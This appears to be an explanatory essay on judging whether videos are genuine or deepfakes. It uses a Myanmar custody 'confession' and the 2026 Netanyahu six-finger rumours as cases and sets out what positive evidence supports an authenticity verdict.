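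Calling the video "genuine" would still have been a poor verdict. A camera probably did record Phyo Min Thein, but the military presented his words as a confession. If he spoke under duress, that context is false, and the recording is hardly evidence that he handed over any gold. A better verdict would have been: "Probably a real recording of Phyo Min Thein. He was in military custody, and nothing in the video shows that he spoke freely or that his statement is true."

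The case only partly fits the liar's dividend, as MediaCommons' *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset* argues. The doubters already distrusted the military, with good reason, and the idea of a deepfake fitted that distrust. They weren't trying to escape accountability.

### Three videos of Benjamin Netanyahu

On 12 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave a press conference. A blurry still from it seemed to show six fingers on his right hand. X users concluded that the video was AI-generated and that Netanyahu was dead.

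Thompson (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, attributes the apparent extra finger to a shadow on the side of Netanyahu's hand. The full video shows him gesturing with five fingers on each hand. Others pointed to a shirt cuff that appeared and disappeared as a sign that the video was AI-generated. Thompson explains in *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated* (2026) that Netanyahu's jacket sleeves moved up whenever he extended his arms.

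Even without these explanations, one odd frame was poor evidence. A 30-minute press conference filmed at 25 frames a second would have 45,000 frames. If one genuine frame in 10,000 looks wrong by chance, a crowd that inspects all of them should expect to find four or five. Almost any genuine video of that length would contain an odd frame, so finding one barely changes the odds that the video is fake.

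Netanyahu then posted a video from a café near Jerusalem on 15 March, joking about the rumours and showing his hands. Viewers objected that the coffee didn't move, that a pocket seemed to warp and that coffee stains vanished across an obvious cut. The next day he posted a third video, filmed outdoors, and viewers noticed a ring that disappeared in some frames. Chowdhury attributes the disappearance to compression or a drop in the frame rate.

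The chatbot Grok labeled the first two videos AI-generated, citing the six fingers, and X's Community Notes repeated doubts about the later ones, citing the ring. Both relied on mistakes users had already made, so they added no independent evidence, although to users they looked like confirmation.

The Indian fact-checking site BOOM sent the café video to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passed it to three expert teams. They looked for signs of face swaps, lip-sync and AI generation, and compared how the man's face and eyes moved. Some tools flagged pixels around the coffee cup, but the experts attributed this to the contrast between the cup and the jacket. They thought the blurred background probably came from a phone's portrait mode. None of the three teams found significant evidence of AI manipulation, and the verdict was "very likely authentic".

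The best evidence that the press conference was real came from how it was broadcast and reported, rather than from the image itself. The Government Press Office broadcast it live, and Tuquero's *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference* lists same-day or next-day reports from Reuters, Bloomberg and others. These reports confirm the event separately if the reporters were in the room or had spoken to people who were. If they all watched the stream, their reports mostly confirm that the stream existed. Even so, a live broadcast is harder to fake than a clip that its publisher had days to prepare.

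### Evidence that footage is genuine

A checker can call footage inauthentic after finding one serious fault, but needs it to pass every test before calling it authentic. Suppose the checker is 95% sure of each of the context, identity and integrity, and that these are independent. The probability that all three hold is only $0.95^3$, or about 86%. Finding no trace of AI or no watermark adds little confidence in any of them, since a real camera could have recorded an impersonator or the wrong event.

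To call footage genuine, a checker therefore needs positive evidence, which is evidence that would be unlikely if the footage were false. The best is often the original file and other material recorded around the same time. For the library clip, the resident might hand over the phone with 12 minutes of the speech, photos of the crowd from just before and a video of the bus ride home. A forger could fake all this, but it would take far more work than faking a nine-second clip, and each extra file gives the checker more places and times to test.

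Recordings from other angles are also strong evidence if different people made them. Suppose a checker would find a second recording for half of genuine speeches, but a convincing second recording for only 1% of invented ones. Finding one multiplies the odds that the speech is genuine by 50. The checker has to make sure that the second video isn't a crop or mirror image of the first. Finding no second recording halves the odds, which is reasonable for a public speech but too much for a shooting on an empty road at night.

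Witnesses are most useful when they know something the clip doesn't show. For example, a librarian might remember that a fire engine interrupted the mayor just after the clip ends. If the full recording contains the siren, the librarian almost certainly heard the speech. Someone who can only repeat the mayor's words may have learned them from the post.

A known place and time make this evidence easier to find. Once the checker knows that the mayor spoke outside the library at 11 a.m. on 2 March, the council diary, the shadows, a shop's security camera and witnesses can all confirm or contradict the clip. These sources can also be wrong independently, since a mistake in the diary wouldn't affect the shadows. Agreement between them is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement between several detectors.

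Gregory told BOOM that human rights groups now ask the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force to examine conflict footage before anyone has challenged it, because they expect the people shown in it to call it AI. This is the best time to collect evidence that the footage is genuine, while the phone that filmed it still holds the original and witnesses still remember details. If nobody did this and only a compressed copy survives, an accurate verdict may be no stronger than "we found no sign of AI, but could not confirm where or when this was filmed".
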